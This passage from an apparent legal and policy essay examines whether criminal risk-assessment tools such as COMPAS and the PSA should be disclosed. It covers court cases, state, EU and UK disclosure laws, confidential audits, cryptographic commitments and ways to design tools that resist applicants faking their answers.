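In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a Supreme Court of Canada case, Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner from the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

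Developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and nobody had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The prison service had known about the complaint for years. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service said in 2005 that it would do the research, and in 2007 two courts relied on that promise when they dismissed an earlier case of Ewert's. The service never completed the work.

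The court ruled seven to two that the service had broken its duty under the federal prisons statute to make sure that its information about offenders was accurate, because it had kept using the tools without checking them. The court didn't find that the tools were biased against Ewert. In practice, as meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported, the service had to review the tools or stop using them.

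The Wisconsin court had faced a similar gap, since nobody had validated COMPAS on the state's own population, and it responded by adding a warning for judges. The Canadian approach is more useful to prisoners because it makes the only party with the necessary records responsible for validating the tool. It also doesn't require publishing the weights, so a vendor could keep its formula secret and still have to show that the tool predicts accurately for the people it scores.

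A ruling like *Ewert* doesn't help someone whose own form has a wrong answer, and Ewert litigated for eighteen years to get his. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, say that only cases like his give outsiders a glimpse of how the prison system makes such decisions. American prisoners may have less to rely on. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that the due process protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine decisions by corrections staff. Those staff use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to give them.

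## Laws that require openness or permit secrecy

Lawsuits are slow, and a successful one may reveal only one person's form. A legislature can require a tool to be disclosed to everyone it scores, without anyone having to sue. A few American states have done this for bail tools, with no exception for preventing gaming. European and British rules allow more secrecy.

### State laws on bail tools

Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically about openness in pretrial risk assessment, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The law's text, in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, lets anyone inspect, audit and test the documents and data that developers used to build or validate a tool. If a court has considered a defendant's score, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind it. Nobody who builds or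 uses a tool can invoke trade secrecy to withhold the development records in discovery, the process by which each side in a case obtains evidence from the other.

An earlier version of the Idaho bill would have banned any tool until someone had shown it to be free of bias against legally protected groups, according to *State laws on RATs*, a list of state rules on risk-assessment tools from about 2020. The enacted law has no such ban. It may be easier to agree that people should be able to look for bias than to agree on how much bias is acceptable. The final version passed the state House unanimously, as MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reported.

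The law, which Counsel Stack's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* lists as current in 2026, sets no penalty and assigns no official to enforce it. It applies only to bail, not to sentencing, probation or parole, where agencies mostly use interview-based tools such as the LSI-R.

California's law of the same year is more specific. *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (LegiScan, 2019) requires pretrial agencies to publish each tool's items, scoring rules, weights and validation studies. When an agency chooses a tool, it must make sure that it will be able to publish all this. A California county therefore can't sign a secrecy contract and later cite it to refuse disclosure, as Kentucky's prison system did with Donald Lynch. Any California county that kept using the COMPAS pretrial scale would have had to publish the weights that equivant was keeping secret.

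New York and Illinois give rights mainly to defendants. New York State Senate's *Pretrial services agencies* (2020) lets a defendant and his lawyer get his completed form by asking in writing, and lets anyone get a blank one. Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release* entitles the defence lawyer to the scoring system and lets the defendant challenge the tool's validity.

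| State | What the public can see | What the defence can see as well | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Development and validation records, policies on use | Calculations and data behind the defendant's score | Nothing, on paper |
| California | Items, scoring rules, weights, validation studies | Nothing further under this law | The defendant's own answers |
| New York | Blank form, validation studies, anonymised data | The completed form | Weights, if the form doesn't print them |
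| Illinois | Nothing under this law | The information and scoring system used | Everything, from the public |

California's and New York's laws would work better together. California's law would let Marvin learn that having no job worsens his score by two points, but it wouldn't entitle him to find out whether the officer had recorded him as unemployed. Under New York's law, he could see the officer's entry but might not learn how much it affected his score.

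The PSA contains little that a defendant can fake, which might make these laws look easy to pass, but they also cover tools that contain more. Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* provides validation studies of four tools that the state's courts have used: the PSA, Ohio's pretrial tool and two versions of Virginia's. The Ohio tool and the original Virginia one count employment and drug use, and their weights are public. California requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, so a steady fall in accuracy would eventually show up. Gaming would not be the only possible cause, since a change in policing could also lower accuracy, but the fall would be better evidence of gaming than anyone has now.

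Congress took a greater risk of gaming with PATTERN, the federal prison tool. The First Step Act gave the Attorney General 210 days to develop and publish a tool, according to Counsel Stack's *Development of risk and needs assessment system*. PATTERN counts things prisoners can change, such as the programmes they complete, and a prisoner's risk category affects how early he can leave. Prisoners therefore have a strong reason to lower their scores, and years in which to do it. Congress still required publication, presumably because it wanted them to respond by enrolling in programmes.

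Most states have no comparable rule. The entries in *State laws on RATs* mainly concern whether courts must use a tool. Kentucky, for example, requires judges to consider a pretrial assessment. Vermont and West Virginia require that the defendant receive the results, which may be only a score.

Virginia requires a human to make every decision about bail, sentencing and parole, and allows any legal challenge to a tool's prediction, but that rule doesn't give the defendant anything to base a challenge on. Recent proposals are mostly about police use of AI. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) would make police name any AI they used in an investigation, including risk scoring, and describe its role. In February a House committee postponed the bill to the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026). Wooten (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police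 use of artificial intelligence* that New York legislators were still weighing at the end of November how much oversight police AI needs. The sponsors of a similar New Jersey bill said they wanted to understand how police use the technology before settling on restrictions, according to Janoski's *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026).

### The federal bill on forensic software

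Congress has considered a broader limit on trade secrecy, aimed mainly at software that analyses evidence. The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have given defendants a working copy of any such program used in their case, along with its source code and earlier versions. Prosecutors could have used the results only if a federal standards agency had tested the program and its developers had waived any legal claims against defence teams that examined it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Takano (2024), the sponsors complained that judges consistently sided with developers. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now lists the bill as defunct.

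A murder case in Chicago illustrates the sponsors' concern. *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency* (Rowe and Prior, 2022) describes how prosecutors charged Michael Williams based on evidence from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones with a secret algorithm for recognising gunfire. The algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, and placed it about a mile from the alleged scene, but company analysts later changed both results. When Williams's lawyers challenged the changes and asked for the operating protocols, prosecutors withdrew the evidence. They eventually dropped the case, after Williams had spent eleven months in jail.

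Publishing the microphones' locations might help a future gunman avoid detection. But Williams couldn't alter a sound the system had already recorded, so fear of gaming didn't justify keeping the analysts' changes from his lawyers.

The bill would have done less for people with risk scores, because it defined forensic software as software that processes, analyses or interprets evidence, and a bail score is a forecast. A broader clause would have abolished the trade secret privilege for any relevant evidence in federal criminal proceedings, so a federal defendant might have used it to demand the weights behind a secret score. Eric Loomis couldn't have used it, because a Wisconsin state court sentenced him.

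### What records requests have produced

Anyone can make a public-records request, including people whom the tool will never score. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba 2020) presents this as the main advantage of records laws. Defendants are often too poor to fight a vendor, but these laws let journalists and campaigners do so. Bloch-Wehba also argues that the laws cast doubt on contracts that promise vendors broad secrecy.

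Requests for records have had uneven results. One gave ProPublica the Broward County scores, and another gave EPIC Idaho's LSI-R scoring guide, but Lynch couldn't get his own answers. In the most systematic attempt, described in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs used by governments. In almost every case, they didn't receive enough information to judge the program. Sweeping claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle, but a bigger one was that agencies often had no records of how a tool worked or why its developers had designed it that way.

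A right to see an agency's records is of little use if the agency has no records about the tool. Idaho's law addresses this problem by covering the developer's records, and California's law does so by allowing agencies to use only tools they can explain in public.

Contracts also keep information secret. Rowe and Prior cite a 2015 contract that barred Fresno from disclosing ShotSpotter's data. When the economist Jennifer Doleac asked the company for data to study, it wanted $50,000 per city. Since the company was willing to sell its data to a researcher, its main worry was evidently not that criminals would learn from it.

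### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI to predict crime and puts detailed duties on others, which it calls high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that scored people only by their address, debts and type of car would be illegal. The ban doesn't apply to systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

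Tools that predict offending or reoffending on a broader basis are high-risk under the Act. Their developers must test their accuracy, design them for human oversight, and give documentation to regulators and the agencies that use them. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the weights. It may not apply to the simplest tools, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only execute rules written by people. An officer who adds up nine items on paper is probably not using AI as the Act defines it, even though statisticians derived the points from data.

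Developers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Article 49 puts entries for law enforcement, migration and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so this section would also hold entries for tools used in prisons and probation. Keeping these entries secret does almost nothing to prevent gaming. They cover matters such as a system's name, provider and purpose, and a prisoner can't improve his score just by knowing that a tool exists, which he will learn anyway when an officer interviews him.

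When an agency relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marvin could learn that his missed court dates counted against him, but not by how much. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and Article 86 itself has no test for deciding whether the risk of gaming justifies secrecy.

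The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems but left the duties on risk management, data and oversight unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes mainly bought time. The ban on prediction by profiling is in force, but because of the delay, the right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

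### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law on explaining scores is most developed for credit scoring. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit too weak. The EU's general data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more detail, citing trade secrecy.

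In February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that the company could tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

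The Court also ruled that a company claiming the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as an Austrian statute did.

Marvin could be given the kind of explanation the Court suggested, such as "If you had had a job, your rating would have been medium." He could understand and check it without seeing the formula, but it would also help someone planning to fake a job. The ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's data, so it left open whether a fear of gaming could justify a vaguer explanation.

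The ruling doesn't bind police, prosecutors or prisons when they are dealing with crime. A separate EU directive governs the data they hold, and lets countries restrict a person's access to their own data when that access would interfere with preventing crime or carrying out sentences.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud case

A Dutch court considered the gaming argument in a case about System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined data from several government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued, and the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour.

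In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that nobody could check the system, though they accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't find the fear of gaming unfounded. The two sides disagreed about how sophisticated SyRI was, and the government hadn't given even the judges verifiable information to settle the point. People had no good way to defend themselves against a risk report. The authorities had also used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court couldn't rule out discrimination without seeing the indicators.

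The Dutch government didn't appeal the SyRI ruling. The weakest part of its case was its refusal to show the risk indicators even to the court, since showing them only to judges would not have helped anyone commit benefit fraud. A government that kept a bail formula secret on the same grounds would have an even weaker case, because SyRI was used to choose whom to investigate, and people who knew its indicators might have avoided investigation.

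### Disclosure rules in the United Kingdom

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in to describe a tool's purpose, its data and the part humans play in its decisions. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The requirement is government policy rather than statute. Its exemptions largely follow those in the Freedom of Information Act, so a department that could refuse to release information about a tool on request can generally leave it out of the record too.

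Section 31, the Act's exception for law enforcement, lets public bodies withhold information if disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" such things as preventing crime, administering justice, controlling immigration or keeping order in prisons. They must then weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for refusing. Anyone refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and appeal to a tribunal.

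Public officials repeatedly object that openness would allow gaming, according to a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute that Sinclair cites. She thinks this concern should count for less when the agency independently verifies the facts it scores.

### Whether anyone has to prove the danger

No regime described here requires data showing that people have gamed a tool, or would, before an agency may keep it secret. Idaho, California, New York and Illinois make no exception for gaming, so the question doesn't arise there. The AI Act keeps the register entries for a whole category of systems from the public without requiring an assessment of each one. Under American federal records law, a risk that an agency could reasonably expect is enough for the law enforcement exemption. The exemption for a company's confidential commercial information requires even less. Since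 the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

The British exception comes closest to setting a standard of proof. The Information Commissioner expects a public body to show how disclosure would cause harm that is real and more than trivial. But a plausible prediction can be enough, so the Home Office doesn't have to produce a case of someone who learned a risk factor and exploited it.

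An agency with a risk-assessment tool could estimate from its own records how many decisions lies could change, which would be much better evidence than a prediction. In the invented county, the ceiling was 66 in 1,000. Agencies may object that such an analysis would teach people how to cheat, but under the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case, an agency could show its figures to a judge in private.

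## Disclosure to courts, experts and auditors only

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company may have to disclose a trade secret to a judge or regulator, who then decides how much the customer sees. Criminal courts can treat risk scores in much the same way. A defendant has to know the formula to game it, and an expert who examines its weights for a court case isn't being scored.

An agency that fears gaming therefore has to decide which layer of the tool to disclose and to whom. The table shows where gaming is a plausible risk if experts, auditors and judges keep what they see confidential.

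| Layer | Public | Scored person | Defence expert | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's existence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Items | Yes, if nobody checks the answers | A little, since the interview reveals most of them | No | No | No |
| The person's own answers | No, but they are private | A little, at the next interview | No | No | No |
| Weights | Yes, where the scoring isn't obvious | Yes, where the scoring isn't obvious | No | No | No |
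| Cut-offs | Only with the weights | Only with the weights | No | No | No |
| Development data | No, but they are private | No, but they are private | No | No | No |
| Validation results | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code | Same as the weights | Same as the weights | No | No | No |
| Key to a lie scale | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

For a tool like the PSA, which does not use defendants' statements, nearly every cell would be "no". For the LSI-R and COMPAS, the risk is limited to the first two columns.

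It is harder to decide whether defence lawyers should see the weights. A public defender may represent dozens of people who will sit through the same interview, and she will still know the weights when she advises the next client. Disclosure to an outside statistician who never meets the clients is safer, though a statistician could also leak them.

### Flores v. Stanford

The best example of a court trying limited disclosure of a risk score is a lawsuit over parole in New York. Carlos Flores and Lawrence Bartley sued the state's parole commissioners in March 2018, and six more prisoners joined them that summer. All eight were serving sentences with a maximum of life for crimes they committed before they turned 18. They said the board kept refusing them parole despite evidence that they had matured. In September 2019, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*,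 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let them argue that the board was violating the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment and their right to due process.

New York's rules require the parole board to consider COMPAS scores and to give reasons if it departs from them. The prisoners alleged that the formula sometimes counts youth against people, whereas the US Supreme Court treats youth as a reason for leniency. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. By 26 he had been refused parole three times and had a high score for violence. Northpointe had confirmed that age was an input but hadn't revealed how much it counted.

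In February 2021 the court ordered the company to hand over the two regression models behind the general and violent recidivism scales, along with the comparison data, the records from several jurisdictions that Northpointe used to build COMPAS and to turn raw scores into ratings. A later order limited these documents to eight named lawyers, counting both sides, who couldn't discuss them with the prisoners or the commissioners. The commissioners, who relied on the scores, therefore still couldn't see how COMPAS produced them.

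Experts needed Northpointe's written consent for access, or a ruling overriding its objection. The prisoners chose Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist who had tried to reconstruct the formula from Florida records. She had said publicly that somebody should put Northpointe out of business. The company refused, saying that her access would threaten its "very existence".

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion & Order* of September 2021 settled the dispute by balancing a party's need to have its chosen expert read the documents against the owner's interest in keeping them from a potential competitor. Under this test, the judge considers whether the expert takes part in competitive decisions or related research, how likely an accidental disclosure is, and how much a ban would hurt the party that wants the expert. The judge also considers the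 timing and scope of any restriction, and whether someone else could do the work just as well. Northpointe had to show good cause for a restriction.

It argued that the documents hardly mattered because only Delima, among the eight, had a high score. Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy disagreed, because all eight claimed that the formula was biased against young offenders, and a person's youth can raise his score even if the score is still low. She also accepted that the prisoners' lawyers, who already had the documents, couldn't understand them without Rudin.

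McCarthy found Rudin's comments "troubling" but didn't think they made her a competitor of Northpointe. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the court's orders. Her view that the formula should be public didn't depend on knowing what was in it. McCarthy thought it hard to imagine Rudin accidentally disclosing specific values.

The ruling let Rudin see the documents, which Northpointe had to supply on paper, but she couldn't copy, scan or "manipulate" them. Read literally, this would stop a statistician from loading the comparison data into a computer, which is how she would normally check whether the data suited people convicted as children. Rudin also couldn't use the documents in other projects or discuss them with anyone outside the approved group. At the end of the case, the lawyers had to return the documents and she had to destroy her notes.

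No judgment on COMPAS followed. In February 2023 the court told the two sides to discuss a settlement, and they were in mediation that May. In 2025 the corrections department proposed a rule requiring the board to give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth, and said this would help settle the suit, according to WRVO's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier for juvenile* (2025). In March 2026 the NYS Register (2026), the state's official bulletin of rules, still listed the proposal as pending, with its notice due to expire on 13 August. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

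The rule would set out how the board should reason about youth, but would not disclose the formula. New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) supported it and asked for a clause to stop the board from holding immaturity against applicants who are still young when they apply. The prisoners had made much the same complaint about COMPAS. The lawsuit may therefore change parole in New York without the public ever learning how much Delima's age added to his score.

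### If the feared harm had been gaming

Northpointe worried about competitors, and the ruling contains no mention of prisoners gaming the tool. The order would also have guarded against gaming, because it kept the documents from the prisoners.

Some of McCarthy's reasoning wouldn't carry over to a claim about gaming, however. Quoting an appeals court, she noted that the harm to Northpointe "involves money, not public safety", and that a court can usually repair such harm with an injunction or damages. The quotation comes from a 2010 ruling that kept reports by undercover New York police officers from opposing lawyers, because a leak could have put people in danger. A county could argue that gaming, like a leak of those reports, endangers people, since no payment would undo a crime committed by someone who had cheated to get released.

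But the county would have to support that claim. Under the test the court applied to Northpointe, a party must normally show that disclosure would cause a "clearly defined, specific and serious injury", which is a stricter standard than most public disclosure laws set. A general worry that people might lie would probably not meet it, but an estimate of how many decisions lying could change would at least give a judge something to consider. The county would also need to explain how the weights would get from the expert to the prisoners.

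The risk of accidental disclosure also comes from different people. McCarthy explained that it is usually serious when the expert also advises a competitor, because people can't easily ignore what they have learned. When the concern is gaming, the risk comes from the lawyer who prepares clients for interviews. A court worried about this could let the expert see the weights and the lawyer see only the expert's conclusions.

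### Trade secrets in criminal cases

*Flores* was a civil case. In some criminal cases, vendors have claimed a privilege to withhold trade secrets from the defence altogether. Rebecca Wexler, the lawyer who told Glenn Rodríguez's story, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise such a privilege. Trade secret law protects companies against competitors, and a defendant is not a competitor. Wexler thinks the privilege gives companies more protection than trade secret law itself does, and that it is unnecessary because a judge can order the defence not to pass the information on.

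A vendor could answer that protective orders are harder to enforce when there are many of them. If every defendant with a COMPAS score could demand the weights, lawyers across the country would hold copies, and somebody would eventually lose one. That risk is a reason to limit copying, or to have one expert examine the formula on behalf of many defendants, but it is a weak reason to refuse all of them access.

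Wexler's argument also doesn't resolve the concern about gaming. A prosecutor who could no longer cite trade secrecy might cite gaming instead, but would then have to explain why a protective order is enough to protect a company's most valuable secret but not a list of point values.

New Jersey's appeals court took a position close to Wexler's in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use results from TrueAllele, which does the same job as the New York lab's DNA software. The defence asked for the source code to challenge the program's reliability before trial. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy, but held that the defence needed an independent look at software that could help convict the defendant. Inspecting the program is a big job even for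 an expert, because it has about 170,000 lines of code.

The *Pickett* ruling helps people with risk scores only indirectly. A judge has to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, but Eric Loomis had no right to such a hearing at sentencing. New Jersey defendants don't need the ruling for bail, because the state uses the PSA, whose formula is public. Still, if a court can order a company to show a defence expert 170,000 lines of code, it has little reason to treat eight weights as too sensitive to disclose.

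### The information paradox

Judges often can't tell whether a secret deserves protection without examining it. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, give the example of a music streaming service that spends millions on an algorithm for matching songs to listeners' moods. Secrecy rewards a useful investment if the algorithm only does that, but it hides harm if the company secretly designed the algorithm to pay musicians less or to discriminate against some of them. The law should protect only the first kind of algorithm, but outsiders can't tell the two apart.

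A biased formula can meet the legal tests for a trade secret, which require a company to show that the information is secret, that the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that it gains economic value from the secrecy. Charging a fee for secrecy wouldn't separate honest companies from those with something to hide, because the latter would pay at least as willingly. Buccafusco and colleagues don't expect a general solution and recommend separate limits for particular fields.

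They count bail and sentencing algorithms among the hard cases, and *Flores* fits their description fairly well. The prisoners' lawyers assumed in their written arguments that the documents were trade secrets. At the hearing they suggested otherwise, since Northpointe had already published the inputs. McCarthy said they had raised the point too late, so she protected the documents without anyone testing whether they met the definition of a trade secret.

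Yet the paradox is less severe for risk scores than for fracking fluid or aircraft software, two of their other examples, because a score's error profile can be measured without the formula. Confidential disclosure also lets someone examine the formula without ending its secrecy. Buccafusco and colleagues accept that showing information to a judge or agency is compatible with trade secrecy, but object that judges and agencies often lack the resources to analyse it. That objection is serious for a large program, but if the court allows her to use a computer, a competent statistician might need only a few days to analyse a weighted sum of eight items.

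### Confidential audits

An audit has an advantage over an expert in a single case because the auditor can publish her findings. A county could give her the weights, the completed forms and the later court and arrest records, under a contract that forbids her to reveal the weights. She would recalculate the scores, check a sample of the answers and report how often each kind of mistake occurred. Cofone and Strandburg propose a presumption in favour of disclosure that an agency's error rates could trigger. The audit could also supply the explanation the agency would then have to give.

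Suppose that 23% of a county's forms contain at least one wrong input that counts. An auditor who checked 200 forms at random would expect to find about 46 such forms. She could then tell the county with reasonable confidence that the true rate was between 17% and 29%, which is easily precise enough to show that something is wrong.

If the county scores 10,000 people a year, about 2,300 of them have a mistake on their form, and the audit has identified 46. The others have to find the mistakes themselves, so they need to see the answers on their own forms, as the Kansas court ordered for John Walls.

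Audits also go out of date when the software changes, as the state commission's approval of New York's DNA program did after the lab modified the program. And a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems, so the county or a court should hire the auditor.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Cryptography can be used to detect a change like the one in New York while the rule stays secret. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed two tools. The first is a cryptographic commitment, in which an agency publishes a string of digits that fixes its rule without revealing it, so the agency can't later claim to have committed to a different one. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the agency prove a statement to anyone, such as that a decision came from the committed rule, without disclosing anything more.

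A simple points tool needs only a standard method called a Pedersen commitment. For each weight *w*, the county picks a random number *r*, which it keeps, and publishes

C = gʷ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers, and each multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime. The random number *r* hides the weight. Finding a different weight that gives the same *C* would require solving a mathematical problem that is assumed to be too hard for anyone.

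Multiplying these commitments adds up the weights inside them. Marvin's five answers were coded 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so he can calculate C₁ × C₂² × C₄ × C₅ from the published numbers, leaving out the item coded zero. The county gives him his score of 10 and the matching sum of random numbers, R = r₁ + 2r₂ + r₄ + r₅. If the result equals g¹⁰ × hᴿ, the county used the committed weights on his answers. If an official had used a heavier weight for him than for other people, the check would fail. His lawyer could run it in a second with free software.

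Even a proof that reveals only the score can expose a short formula, and better cryptography can't remove this weakness. If the formula has five weights, five defendants with sufficiently different answers could pool their forms and scores and solve for the weights. A county could reduce the leak by using a more elaborate proof and telling defendants only their category, but enough defendants' categories would eventually narrow down the weights too.

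The check also doesn't test whether the answers are true. If the officer wrongly recorded Marvin as unemployed, the county could still prove that it had correctly added two points for unemployment. The invented answers in Colombia's poverty census would mostly have passed too. The proof cannot show that the rule is just, either. A formula that added five points for living in a poor neighbourhood would pass as long as the county applied it to everyone.

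Commitments are most useful alongside an audit. If the auditor examines the committed rule, later checks can show whether the county is still using it. If New York's lab had published a commitment to its DNA program when the commission approved it, the added function would have required a new commitment, and the commission would have had a reason to ask what had changed.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

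More recent work tries to prove properties of the rule itself. *FairProof* (Yadav et al., 2024) describes a method for neural networks. A company commits to its model, and each person who gets a decision also gets a certificate of how far that decision would stay the same for similar people who differ in traits such as sex. A zero-knowledge proof lets that person verify that the company calculated the certificate correctly.

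A similar proof could cover a whole group of defendants. The vendor commits to its formula, and an auditor supplies records of people whose later conduct is known. The vendor runs the hidden formula on those records and proves that the share of harmless people who get a high rating is at most, say, five percentage points higher in one group than in another. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. In the invented example with false-positive rates of 9% and 20%, the vendor couldn't produce a valid proof.

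Much depends on who picks the records, because a vendor could choose cases on which its tool does well. It matters just as much who picks the definition of fairness. Northpointe and ProPublica could each have produced a sound proof for its own definition without settling the argument over COMPAS.

Agencies don't need proofs like these for most tools now in use, because they can calculate the error rates from their own records. The cryptography would be worth using if a vendor ran a complex model on its own computers and the county couldn't tell whether the audited version was the one scoring its defendants.

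### Who gets to use limited disclosure

The *Flores* prisoners got their order almost three years after they sued, and permission for their expert took seven more months. Cravath, a large corporate law firm, lists the case among its unpaid work. A defendant with a bail hearing on Monday doesn't have that much time or a firm like that to represent him. Even if he knew he was entitled to an expert, he would have to find one and persuade a court to pay.

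The secrecy also multiplies the cost. McCarthy's order confined the documents to one lawsuit, so the next prisoner who wants to know how COMPAS counts youth has to seek them again. If an expert charged $300 an hour and needed 20 hours to understand the formula, a hundred defendants who each hired one would spend $600,000. One court-appointed expert, whose report every defendant could cite, would cost $6,000.

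Even when a lawyer wins disclosure, the client may not learn how he was scored. Suppose Marvin's lawyer learns under a protective order how much his missed court dates counted. She can tell the judge in a sealed filing, but she can't tell Marvin, so he may not think to mention that his mother was in hospital that week. The person scored should at least get his own answers, even when a court lets only experts see the weights.

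Rudin's position shows how limited disclosure can keep findings from the public. Access to the real formula would let her check her published estimate of the effect of age, but she couldn't publish the answer, and McCarthy warned her not to give even the impression that she was using what she had seen. A better order would keep the formula's numbers secret but let experts publish their conclusions. An expert could then say publicly that youth raises a violence score more than any conviction does, if that proved true. This wouldn't help prisoners game the score, because they can't fake their age or convictions.

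## Designing tools that can be published

Protective orders and confidential audits are only necessary if a tool contains something worth hiding. A designer can identify the items people could fake if they knew the formula, then remove them or make them harder to fake. An agency can then publish the whole tool. The redesigned tool may be less accurate, and its scores may stop reflecting real changes in people's lives.

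### Four ways to reduce gaming

The bluntest method is to drop every item that relies on an unchecked answer. A developer can measure how much accuracy an item adds by fitting the formula with and without it, then comparing how well each version ranks people by risk when their records were not used in the fitting. Leaving interview answers out of the PSA did not reduce its accuracy.

If an item helps predict failure, some lying won't make it worthless. Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants, half of them employed, and that 15% of the employed and 30% of the jobless fail on release. If 100 typical jobless defendants claim to have jobs, the failure rate among people recorded as employed rises to 17.5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12.5. If 250 lied, the gap would still be 10 points. A designer who cared only about accuracy might therefore keep the item.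 The better reason to drop it is that honest jobless defendants would get worse scores than liars in the same position.

The second method is to keep the item and verify the answer. A county could give credit for a job only when a payslip or tax record confirms it. But people who work for cash, many of whom are poor, would lose credit for real work. Half credit for an unconfirmed job would help them, but it would also give half the benefit to anyone who lies about having a job.

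A designer can also base each item on more evidence, so that faking it takes more effort. Marvin's cousin can write one letter in five minutes. To fake two years of wages in the tax records, he would have to report Marvin as an employee and pay tax on a salary that Marvin never received. But the additional evidence is usually older. Someone who found his first steady job last month would get full credit from a tool that counts only current employment, and almost none from a tool that counts the past two years.

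Finally, developers can refit the formula to recent cases, which gives less weight to items that lying has made less predictive and also corrects for changes unrelated to gaming. Caroline Wang, Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues (2023) built models on records from Florida and Kentucky and concluded that developers should fit a separate model for each place and update it over time. But each revision changes the rules for people who relied on the old ones. If the county halves the credit for a job just after Marvin finds one, he gains less than he expected from the published formula. An agency could reduce this unfairness by announcing revisions in advance and honouring the old points for a fixed period.

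### What short rules give up

A tool that uses only facts from official records will usually be short. Most studies have found that short tools predict about as well as long or secret ones.

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) tested point systems that a person could add up by hand, using records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994. These did about as well as much more complex machine-learning models. Angelino and co-authors devised the three-part rule about young men and repeat offenders that Rudin and colleagues later used as an example. Rudin and colleagues cite both results and say that a judge could memorise such models and apply them without a calculator. Rudin co-wrote both studies and campaigns for open formulas, but some of the evidence comes from other researchers. Her article also cites a 2013 comparison by Tollenaar and van der Heijden, and two other researchers ran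 the best-known test.

Dressel and Farid (2018) tested a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, on ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants in Broward County. Its predictions were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

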